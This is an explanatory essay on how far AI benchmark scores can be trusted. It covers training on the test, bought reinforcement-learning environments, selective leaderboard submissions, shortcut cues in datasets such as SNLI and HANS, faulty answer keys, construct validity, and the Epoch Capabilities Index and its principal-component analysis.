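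Average agreement between two benchmarks, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 before the practice to 0.76 after it. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of models that both benchmarks put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If we ignore ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of pairs of models before the practice and 88% after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

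A single factor then explained 86% of the variation in scores. This result is relevant to whether scores rise together because of one general ability (the "deep" account) or because developers happen to work on many skills at once (the "contingent" account).

The prediction held up well, but both studies come from Hardt's group, and the largest model in the newer one has 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues also point out that scores after equal practice measure a model's potential. Someone who plans to use a model without training it further should still look at its score before the extra practice.

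### Buying practice tasks

Many newer benchmarks test how well a model works with software over many steps. A list of questions is poor practice for that, so developers use reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of automatically scored practice tasks. For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use these environments.

The model attempts each task several times, and a grader, usually software tests or another language model, scores each attempt. A training program then makes the successful attempts more likely. In a common method called GRPO, the weight given to attempt j is

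A_j = (R_j − mean of all R) / standard deviation of all R

where R_j is the attempt's score. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, the attempts don't differ and the model learns nothing from the task.

Builders want tasks that the current model sometimes passes. Several interviewees asked for a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. Benchmark designers also look for hard but possible tasks that software can grade. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the best people to build training tasks are probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used".

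Some environments closely resemble benchmarks. A typical coding task gives the model a software project with a bug and checks whether its fix passes the tests, as SWE-bench Verified does. Prime Intellect, which offers bounties for new environments, has listed prominent benchmarks among the sources to build from. Other environments imitate commercial products such as Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal. SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, also lists imitations of Slack, Salesforce and Gmail, and says builders can combine several products into one simulated workplace.

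Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a detailed copy of a product like Slack. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

At those prices, a set of 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, would cost between $100,000 and $1 million. A billion dollars would buy at least a thousand such sets. A large developer can therefore afford to prepare for many unrelated tests separately, which weakens the argument from breadth.

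Developers can check the training data they buy or build for copies of test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, to find identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. But a training set could pass this check and still give the model a lot of practice at the test's form.

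### Whether the practice carries over

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.87 points on the kinds of task they had trained on and lost 3.19 points on other kinds.

One coding model strongly influenced these averages, because it gained 30.12 points in its own field and lost 23.31 elsewhere. If the averages count all 18 models equally, the pattern is weaker but still present without this model, with an average gain of 1.3 points and an average loss of 2.0.

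The 18 models also differed in their data and training methods. Hu and colleagues therefore trained three copies of one small model with the same settings, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. Training on mathematics improved results in code and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on knowledge-heavy subjects improved results in mathematics and code, but did not reliably help with other knowledge-heavy subjects. The researchers think gains carry over when two tasks need similar reasoning steps.

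In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters as an agent in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. In their preliminary experiments, scores in the unseen environments fell as the score in the training environment rose. How well a model performed in the unseen environments depended on which one it had trained in.

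| Training environment | Task | Information to process | Planning needed | Performance in other environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Find a product in an online shop | High | Low | Medium |
| Sokoban | Push a box to a target on a grid | High | High | High |
| ALFWorld | Do household chores | Low | Medium | Low |
| SciWorld | Do laboratory tasks | Medium | High | High |

The household chores in ALFWorld and the laboratory tasks in SciWorld involve similar actions, such as moving objects between containers. Yet training on the box puzzle prepared the model for the laboratory tasks better than training on the chores did. Four environments are too few to establish why, but Liu and colleagues also ran a more direct test, adding irrelevant details to what the model saw during training without changing the tasks. This consistently improved its performance in other environments. Training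 on a realistic copy of an office program may therefore build general skill less well than training on a strange puzzle with a lot to keep track of.

Other studies found broader transfer. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), models improved at mathematics, code and science after training in other fields. Training on an even mix of six fields improved reasoning in general, with little sign that the fields interfered with each other. *Reasoning Gym* (2025) reports that in every category of puzzle tested, training on some puzzles improved scores on others in the same category.

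However, transfer to mathematics is easy to find. According to the cross-domain study, earlier work showed that even spurious rewards, which don't depend on the right answer, can make a model better at mathematics. So a model that improves at mathematics after training on something else may just be making better use of what it learned in pretraining.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) found that practice in any of four fields improved mathematics scores, but logic and puzzle scores barely changed unless the model had practised those tasks. The cross-domain study also found little transfer to logic, simulation or questions about tables.

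Some score losses, like some gains, may be superficial. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that coding practice improved most other scores for a model already trained to follow instructions. A model without that training picked up rigid habits from the coding data, which made it harder for the grading software to extract its answers to other kinds of question. The study also found that mathematics practice helped with puzzles but often reduced coding scores.

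Practice seems to carry over well to similar tasks and to fields the model already knows from pretraining, but poorly to most others. The experiments used small models, usually with practice in one field at a time. The leading developers train much larger models on far more varied tasks, and practice may carry over better in their models.

### Picking the best of 27 variants

Besides training for a test, a developer can submit many versions of a model and keep the one with the best score, as in the earlier example with 1,000 versions. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, has no fixed questions. Users type whatever they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, usually scaled so that a model d points ahead of another beats it with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

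*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and luck in the voting gives each score a random error with standard deviation σ. The chance that all 27 scores are less than zσ above the true value is Φ(z)²⁷, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. For z = 1.95, this is 0.9744²⁷, or about 50%. So the highest score is more than 1.95σ too high half the time, and on average it is almost exactly 2σ too high.

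We can estimate σ from an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. If these are 95% margins, σ is about 10, so the best of 27 would gain about 20 points. A 20-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 53% instead of 50%. This is a small advantage, but four other models ranked between the two identical entries.

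LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The two estimates are compatible. The highest of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard deviations too high, so a gain of 11 points implies a σ of about 5, as expected with more votes. With that σ, the highest of 27 scores would gain about 10 points.

Singh and colleagues also ran simulations with larger effects, reporting a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions in one place and about 100 points for 10 versions in another. These gains would require standard deviations of about 27 and 65 points. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and its argument about the size of the effect is stronger than theirs.

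LMArena also says the luck disappears as new votes arrive. If the leaderboard averages old and new votes, another 3,000 votes would halve an 11-point error. LMArena promised that if more than 10 versions had been in testing at once, it would mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. It denies favouring large companies and says any developer can submit as many versions as LMArena's system has room for. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on it.

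In practice, versions differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score is partly sensible. If true differences and luck each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the scores have a standard deviation of about 14. The highest of 27 scores is then about 28 points above average, and half of that lead comes from true differences. LMArena considers it good that developers can find their best model this way. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, replies that hiding the other scores encourages developers to game the leaderboard.

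Even the real half may not carry over to other tests, because it measures how much Arena users like the answers. Fresh votes can't correct this, as they come from the same kind of user. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on the Arena itself. That objection is fair, though Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena.

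### Is wide practice overfitting or learning?

People who consider this kind of training overfitting argue that it stops a benchmark from predicting how a model will do elsewhere. If a developer buys thousands of practice tasks in the same form as the test, the score mostly measures skill at that form. The multiple-choice results are a clear case, since people mistook better handling of lettered options for greater knowledge.

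Developers pay for training environments that copy individual programs, which also fits this view. An office worker who knows one spreadsheet program can learn another in an afternoon. If AI models were that flexible, developers would have little reason to buy a separate copy of each program. On this view, benchmarks saturate quickly because developers keep adding new kinds of task to the practice set, and a model will still fail at any kind they have not added.

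The opposing view is that practice builds real skill, as it does for a surgeon who has done a thousand operations. Many practice tasks are also things people want done, such as fixing a bug or filing an expense report, so a model that learns to do them, rather than to fool the grader, has become more useful. Practice on a wide range of tasks may also produce general methods. Barber and Denain quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that models trained on many checkable tasks "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans".

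Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the practice to altitude training. At the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban such training, and athletes came to see it as a good way to prepare. The researchers likewise want to give every model the same preparation instead of forbidding it.

The two sides make different predictions about how much practice a model needs to learn a new kind of task. If wide practice builds flexible ability, a model that has learned a hundred kinds of task should need far fewer examples to learn the next one than a model that has learned ten. If wide practice only adds separate skills, both models should need about the same number. Experiments that train on one field at a time can't settle this. The six-field mix improved reasoning in general and is closer to the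 right experiment, but it would take many more fields to see whether the number of examples needed to learn a new one falls.

Whether a gain counts as overfitting depends on the ability people claim for the model. If a model has practised thousands of Python bug fixes and can repair new bugs, the gain is not overfitting when the claim is only that the model can repair Python bugs. The same score is inflated if it is used to claim that the model can design a program from scratch, and it is almost no evidence of whether the model could learn an unfamiliar job.

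## Shortcuts, faulty questions and narrow tasks

A high score can mislead even when the developer has never seen the test questions or trained the model on similar tasks. The questions may contain clues that give away the answers, the official answers may be wrong, or the test may cover much less than its name suggests.

### Guessing the answer from half the question

A shortcut is a pattern in a test that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. Some of the clearest examples come from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

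Researchers built SNLI, a large dataset for this task, by showing crowdworkers photo captions and having them write one hypothesis of each kind per caption. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker wrote that at least three people were on the dock (entailment), that the woman was selling the sticks to help provide for her family (neutral), and that she was not taking money for them (contradiction).

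Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that workers reused a few such tricks. They often made contradictions by adding words like "no" or "nobody", neutral sentences by adding a reason, and entailments by making the caption vaguer. The word "cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many captions described dogs.

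The researchers then trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it chose the right label for 67% of SNLI's test examples, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

To see how much this helped real inference models, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test into easy examples, which the classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, for an overall score of 86.5%. The hard score doesn't measure inference ability alone either, because the clues in those examples tend to point to the wrong label. A model that partly relies on clues will do worse on them than on examples with no clues.

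A fresh test would not have exposed the problem, because new workers following the same instructions would have left the same clues. Having language models write the questions doesn't solve it either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also guess the labels in model-written datasets from half the input. A classifier trained on one model's sentences did well on those of other models, which suggests the models leave similar clues.

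### The HANS test

Another way to find a shortcut is to guess what it is and write questions on which it fails. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were labelling a pair as entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

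Following this rule would have given a model the right answer for 89% of the MultiNLI training pairs with this kind of overlap, since 2,158 supported the rule and 261 contradicted it.

The researchers used templates to generate HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs covering this habit and two narrower versions of it. The habit gives the right answer in half of the pairs and the wrong answer in the rest. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, one of the best language models at the time. All four were almost always right when the habit worked, but in most cases they scored below 10% when it failed. Guessing would have scored 50%.

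Scores near zero show that the models were following a rule that gave the wrong answer, whereas scores near 50% would have shown only that they could not do the task. BERT got 0% when the two sentences differed only in who did what to whom, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data made the problem less severe, so the models could learn to do better from suitable examples. All four had learned the task from one dataset in which the shortcut nearly always gave the right answer. Current general-purpose models learn from far more varied text, so although HANS is good evidence of how shortcuts arise, it is poor evidence of how often today's models use them.

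### Changing the question but not the skill

Researchers can also look for shortcuts by altering existing questions in ways that should not matter. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turns 100 problems from the school arithmetic test GSM8K into templates, then fills in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. A second test, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer.

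In one of these problems, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of the kiwis are smaller than average, which does not change the total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
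| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. One of the two kinds of change supports this much more strongly than the other.

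The drops from new names and numbers are weak evidence. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated this part of the study with 20 of the original models. They fitted an equation that allows for some problems being harder than others:

logit(P) = a + b · (1 if the problem is altered, otherwise 0) + uᵢ

Here P is the chance of a correct answer, uᵢ is the difficulty of template i, and b is the effect of altering the problem. This effect was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 such tests, so the drop is probably real for some models. But it is not the universal weakness the original study described.

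The altered problems also contained larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues measured number size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem. When they accounted for it, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For one small model, Phi-2, the drop disappeared when it wrote a program to do the calculation, which suggests that it had trouble with arithmetic. Only two of the eight seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

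The drops from irrelevant clauses are harder to dismiss. GPT-4o's score barely changed when problems had new numbers, but it fell by about 32 points when they included an irrelevant clause. Some children would probably make the same mistake, since school problems rarely include unnecessary information. But a model that fails for this reason has learned to use every detail in a problem as well as to do arithmetic, and that could cause errors when it works with real documents, which are full of irrelevant details.

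Irrelevant context seems to distract newer models less. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems to test GPT-4o-mini and two models from 2025, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when the researchers added irrelevant context. The comparison with the earlier results is rough because the prompts differed. Developers may also have trained the newer models on this well-known kind of distraction, so the models could still do poorly with an unfamiliar kind.

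### Changing the rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) made a bigger change in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, keeping the reasoning procedure of 11 tasks but altering a rule that people normally take for granted. In one task, models had to add numbers in base 9, where the digits go up only to 8. In ordinary arithmetic 35 + 27 is 62, but in base 9 it is 63, because 5 + 7 makes one nine and three left over. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that counts list items from one instead of zero, and a chessboard with the knights and bishops swapped.

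A model could fail such a task just because it misunderstood the new rule, so the researchers added a simpler check for each task. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given number.

The models, which included GPT-4, did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the normal ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual rules. This seems right for those models, though a drop in performance alone doesn't distinguish them from people, because most adults would also make more mistakes in base 9, at least until they had practised.

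How much a model reasons can also affect its results on unfamiliar puzzles. *A2RBench* (2026) tests abstract reasoning, partly by swapping the symbols in a puzzle for others. On a set of 108 tasks, GPT-5 beat the later GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and used the most text on average. The paper attributes the differences to how much the models reasoned and to their strategies. A model with a low score on an altered test may therefore have stopped reasoning too early on puzzles it could have solved.

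### Do high scores bring consistency?

If models got their high scores from fragile tricks, small changes in wording should often change their answers. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that this sensitivity to wording mostly disappears once a model has mastered a task.

They gave nine open-weight models, whose trained numbers anyone can download, 100 questions from each of six datasets. Every question appeared in 24 versions, which combined:

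- two wordings of the prompt
- two or four worked examples
- no added noise, unusual characters in place of spaces, or random text at both ends
- two settings for how much randomness the model uses in choosing words

A model counted as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Across the models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency.

On IMDB, where the task is to judge whether a film review is positive, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave consistent answers on 81% to 94% of reviews. If a model that is 97% accurate made its errors independently in each version, it would get all 24 versions of a review right only 48% of the time (0.97²⁴). The models therefore made their errors mostly on particular reviews and handled the rest reliably across prompt versions.

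Accuracy and consistency are correlated partly because a model that is always right is also always consistent. But a particular model's accuracy can be a poor guide to its consistency. Two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss differed by one point in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but the larger one was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

The result is still good evidence that high scores on these tests do not depend on a lucky choice of prompt, which counts against one simple form of overfitting. It is weaker evidence against shortcuts, because a model that labels every sentence containing "nobody" as a contradiction will keep doing so when someone adds random text to the prompt.

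Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested only light changes that preserve the meaning, and they warn that the pattern may not hold for other kinds of change. GPT-4o's robustness on the arithmetic problems did depend on the kind of change. It scored 95% on both the original problems and the ones with new numbers, but only 63% when the problems included an irrelevant clause.

### Wrong and disputed answers

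A model with the intended ability will still lose points if the official answers are wrong. Bowman and Dahl distinguish three causes in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021). An annotator may carelessly choose the wrong label, the instructions may be too vague to determine an answer, or reasonable people may disagree. Their example of disagreement is whether someone who ate a burrito also ate a sandwich. Most Americans would say no, but some regulators have said yes.

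Disagreement is common in the datasets they discuss. One study they cite found that 20% of examples across several language inference datasets were significantly ambiguous. In another, 36% of the short answers that annotators gave for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, differed significantly from the majority answer. The official answer to an ambiguous question may still be the most sensible one, so these figures are not error rates.

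Tests that look more objective also contain errors. OpenAI's audits found many faulty tasks in two software benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to correct FrontierMath.

A faulty answer key can hide both mastery and weakness. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, 60 have the wrong official answer. Model A answers every question correctly, so it is marked wrong on those 60 and scores 94%. Model B gets 910 of the 940 sound questions right and gives the official wrong answer to 30 of the faulty ones, so it also scores 94%. Readers who don't know about the errors will think that A still has something to learn. If they find out about the errors, they may assume that B has mastered the subject and overlook the 30 sound questions it got wrong.

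Model B might match the answer key's wrong answers because the key leaked into its training data, or because it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the questions. A model that had memorised the whole key would score 100% and beat model A, even though only model A had demonstrated mastery.

Choosing questions that current models fail can raise the share of faulty ones, because a model that answers correctly will appear to fail a question whose answer key is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong keys. If a model answers 60% of the sound questions correctly and never matches a wrong key, the filter will keep 380 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, raising the faulty share from 5% to nearly 12%. Humanity's Last Exam used a filter like this, which is one reason its expert review and later corrections were important.

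A bigger test makes small differences easier to detect but does not correct errors in the answer key. An improvement from 80% to 81% and one from 98% to 98.1% both remove a twentieth of the errors a model makes. The number of questions needed to detect a difference d between scores near p is roughly proportional to p(1 − p) / d², so the second improvement takes about 12 times as many questions to detect. Bowman and Dahl estimate that it takes about a hundred times as many. A few wrong answers per thousand in the answer key could easily obscure an improvement of a tenth of a point.

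### Narrow tests with broad names

Even a test with no clues to the answers and a perfect answer key can have poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A spelling test, for example, may measure spelling very well but has poor construct validity as a test of writing.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues) compares AI benchmarks to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street book. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the world, but its rooms are an odd assortment, including one just for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. The paper argues that ImageNet and GLUE have the same problem when people treat them as measures of general vision or language understanding, because their makers assembled tasks from available data without a theory of what the general ability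 consists of.

Pollsters can estimate a country's views from a thousand people only because they know roughly who lives there and can choose people from every group. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that make up language understanding, so a benchmark designer can't draw a representative sample of them.

Raji and colleagues object only to some benchmarks. They trace modern benchmarks to speech recognition and translation research in the 1980s, when the tasks were narrow and practical, so a designer could check whether the test matched the job. An aim such as general understanding is too vague to check a test against.

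Bowman and Dahl are more optimistic that better design can fix standard benchmarks. They propose four criteria:

1. Good performance on the benchmark should imply reliable performance on the task in the same subject area.
2. The answers should be accurate and unambiguous.
3. The test should be large or hard enough to detect differences that matter.
4. The benchmark should reveal harmful social biases and should not reward them.

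They know of no simple way to tell whether a benchmark meets the first criterion, but they expect a clear improvement on a valid benchmark to bring a similar improvement on any other valid test of the same task. MultiNLI fails this standard, because models with high scores on it had learned shortcuts that failed on HANS.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Bowman and Dahl want to measure performance on a well-specified task in a particular kind of text, while Raji and colleagues object mainly to claims about abilities that aren't limited in this way. ImageNet is consistent with both positions. A high score on it never amounted to general vision, but its ranking of model designs carried over to ImageNot.

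Some sceptics argue that benchmark scores are a poor guide to general reasoning because a task that requires intelligence in people may not require it in a machine. Chess is the standard example. People once took strong chess as a sign of a powerful mind, but programs reached world-champion level largely by searching enormous numbers of moves, and could do nothing else. The argument is weaker against a single model that plays games, writes software and solves mathematics problems, because a method specialised for one task would not explain its success at the others.

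### What a bar exam predicts

The meaning of a professional exam score depends on who takes the test. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) points out that we can reasonably expect someone who does well on the bar exam to become a competent lawyer. A language model with the same score has shown that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions. We don't yet know whether it can calm a nervous client or use good judgement when the facts are unclear.

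The exam works for people partly because it leaves out skills that nearly every candidate has, such as remembering a conversation from last week, noticing that a client is upset or asking for help when confused. Examiners test legal knowledge because candidates differ in how much they have.

Suppose, as an invented example, that passing the exam makes it 95% likely that a candidate knows enough law, and that 90% of law graduates have the other skills the job needs. If the two are independent, a graduate who passes has an 86% chance of being competent (0.95 × 0.90). A model that passes but has only a 30% chance of having the other skills has a 29% chance of being competent.

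The 95% may also be too high for the model. A graduate has a few months to revise and cannot memorise every published question, so the easiest way to pass is to learn the law. A model may have trained on thousands of past questions with their answers, in which case passing is weaker evidence that it can apply the law to a new case.

Riemer and Peter go too far, however, when they claim that for AI the exam measures only performance on the exam, and that optimising a model for a test makes it better only at that test. Some training does work like that, but training on near-copies of one programming benchmark improved Olmo 3's score on another.

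A test can also predict useful work without showing that a model thinks like a person. Chess ratings predict which of two programs will win, although neither program thinks about chess as people do. A law exam could likewise predict how well models draft contracts. To find out, researchers could give the exam to 20 models, have each draft the same contracts, and ask lawyers to grade the drafts without knowing which model wrote them. If the models with higher exam scores wrote better contracts, a law firm could use the exam to choose between models, whether or not any of them understood the law as a person does.

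Raji and colleagues describe a similar division within AI research between people who use AI to study how minds work and people who want systems useful in particular applications. Benchmarks were developed mainly to serve the second group. Much of the criticism of benchmarks' construct validity targets claims about understanding or general intelligence, which a firm that only wants good contracts doesn't need to make.

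The firm would still need the contract grades, because it couldn't judge the quality of the drafts from exam scores alone. The best model might score 90% on the exam and write acceptable contracts only 40% of the time. Exam scores could also stop predicting contract quality once developers started training for the exam. If they taught their models to handle its question format, scores could rise by ten points while the quality of the contracts stayed the same, and the firm would have to grade a new set of contracts to find out.

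## Whether one general ability explains scores on many benchmarks

Models that do better on one test also tend to do better on tests that have little to do with it, so a high score is some evidence of how well a model will do on other tasks. Epoch AI took pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common and compared how the models ranked on each. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories.

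Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, so benchmarks with results from many years tend to show higher correlations, as Epoch AI cautions. If two tests each have a correlation of 0.8 with release date and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other will be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If their actual correlation is 0.73, the correlation among models released at the same time is only (0.73 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or 0.25. We would still need to explain why scores on so many tests rise together over time.

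### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one score for each model. This is difficult because old and new models have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind funded and some of its researchers co-wrote, introduced the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method is similar to one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

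The index assumes that the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α_b, sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The curve is S-shaped, flat near 0% for models that are far too weak, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%. A program fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to all the known scores together, without using release dates or computing power. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

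For example, take two models with capabilities of 140 and 150, and two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the weaker model should score 1 / (1 + exp(0.08 × 5.4)), or 39%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Epoch AI gives these expected scores:

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Model with capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
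| Model with capability 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same gain in capability adds 20 points on one test and 47 on the other. How much the score rises depends on how much the tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can do a few of them will soon be able to do most.

The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, according to Epoch AI's analysis of data up to 1 September 2026. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Among models that don't, the best score rose by 6 points a year. To go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark, a model's index score has to rise by about 13 points for ARC-AGI and 35 for WeirdML. At 14 points a year, that takes about 11 months for ARC-AGI and two and a half years for WeirdML. A benchmark can therefore saturate quickly because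 its tasks are similar in difficulty, even if general progress is no faster than usual.

Like the benchmarks it uses, the index can be too high for some models because developers can optimise for particular tests. Epoch AI acknowledges this and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do it more. Using many benchmarks limits the effect of tuning for one of them. But if a developer prepared for all 41, the index would rise just as it would if the model had become more able in general.

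### How well one number fits

A single number cannot describe a model with uneven skills. Suppose a third model scores 59% on WeirdML, which suggests a capability of 150, and 25% on ARC-AGI, which suggests 140. The value that minimises the squared errors is about 142, which predicts scores of 43% on WeirdML and 32% on ARC-AGI. The estimate is closer to 140 because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope, so a given difference in score there corresponds to a smaller difference in capability.

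*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that one number per model explained 71% of the variation in scores on a typical benchmark with more than 25 results, and 81% on one with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the fit because the researchers measured it on the same scores they had used to estimate a capability for each of 179 models and a difficulty and slope for each of 38 benchmarks.

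The largest gaps between predicted and actual scores differed by company. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers took this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different skills.

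### Principal components and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for patterns like this. For example, if each model is a dot on a chart, with its mathematics score on the horizontal axis and its coding score on the vertical axis, the dots form a long, thin cloud when the two scores rise together. The first principal component runs along the length of the cloud, and a model's position along it shows roughly how good the model is at both subjects. The second component runs across the cloud and shows which models are unusually good at coding for their mathematics score, or the reverse.

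The method works the same way with 20 tests, although the chart can't be drawn. Each component is a weighted sum of the scores, and the first is weighted to capture as much as possible of the variance, a measure of how much the models differ.

In Epoch AI's data, the first component captured about half the variance. The 12 most heavily weighted benchmarks all had positive weights, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond's science questions to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. A model with a high value on this component therefore tends to do well on all 12.

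"Half the variance" sounds like a separate discovery, but it mostly restates the correlations. If k tests vary equally and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component captures a share of

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If the first principal component explains half the variance in scores on 20 equally correlated tests, the correlation between any two tests is about 0.47. This is true whatever causes the correlation.

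The second component was much smaller. Epoch AI compared it with the components of random data of the same shape and found it borderline significant. It had positive weights for tests in which a model works with software over many steps, such as OSWorld, and negative weights for video questions, a visual test and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness".

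If the component were pure noise, five Claude models would be unlikely to all fall at one end of it. But successive models from one company resemble each other, so they are weaker evidence than five unrelated models would be.

### Filling in missing scores

Principal component analysis needs a complete table of scores, and Epoch AI's table had many gaps. Epoch AI kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, then filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. The lists of the most important benchmarks for the two components include 18 tests in total, so a model with only eight scores had at least ten filled in.

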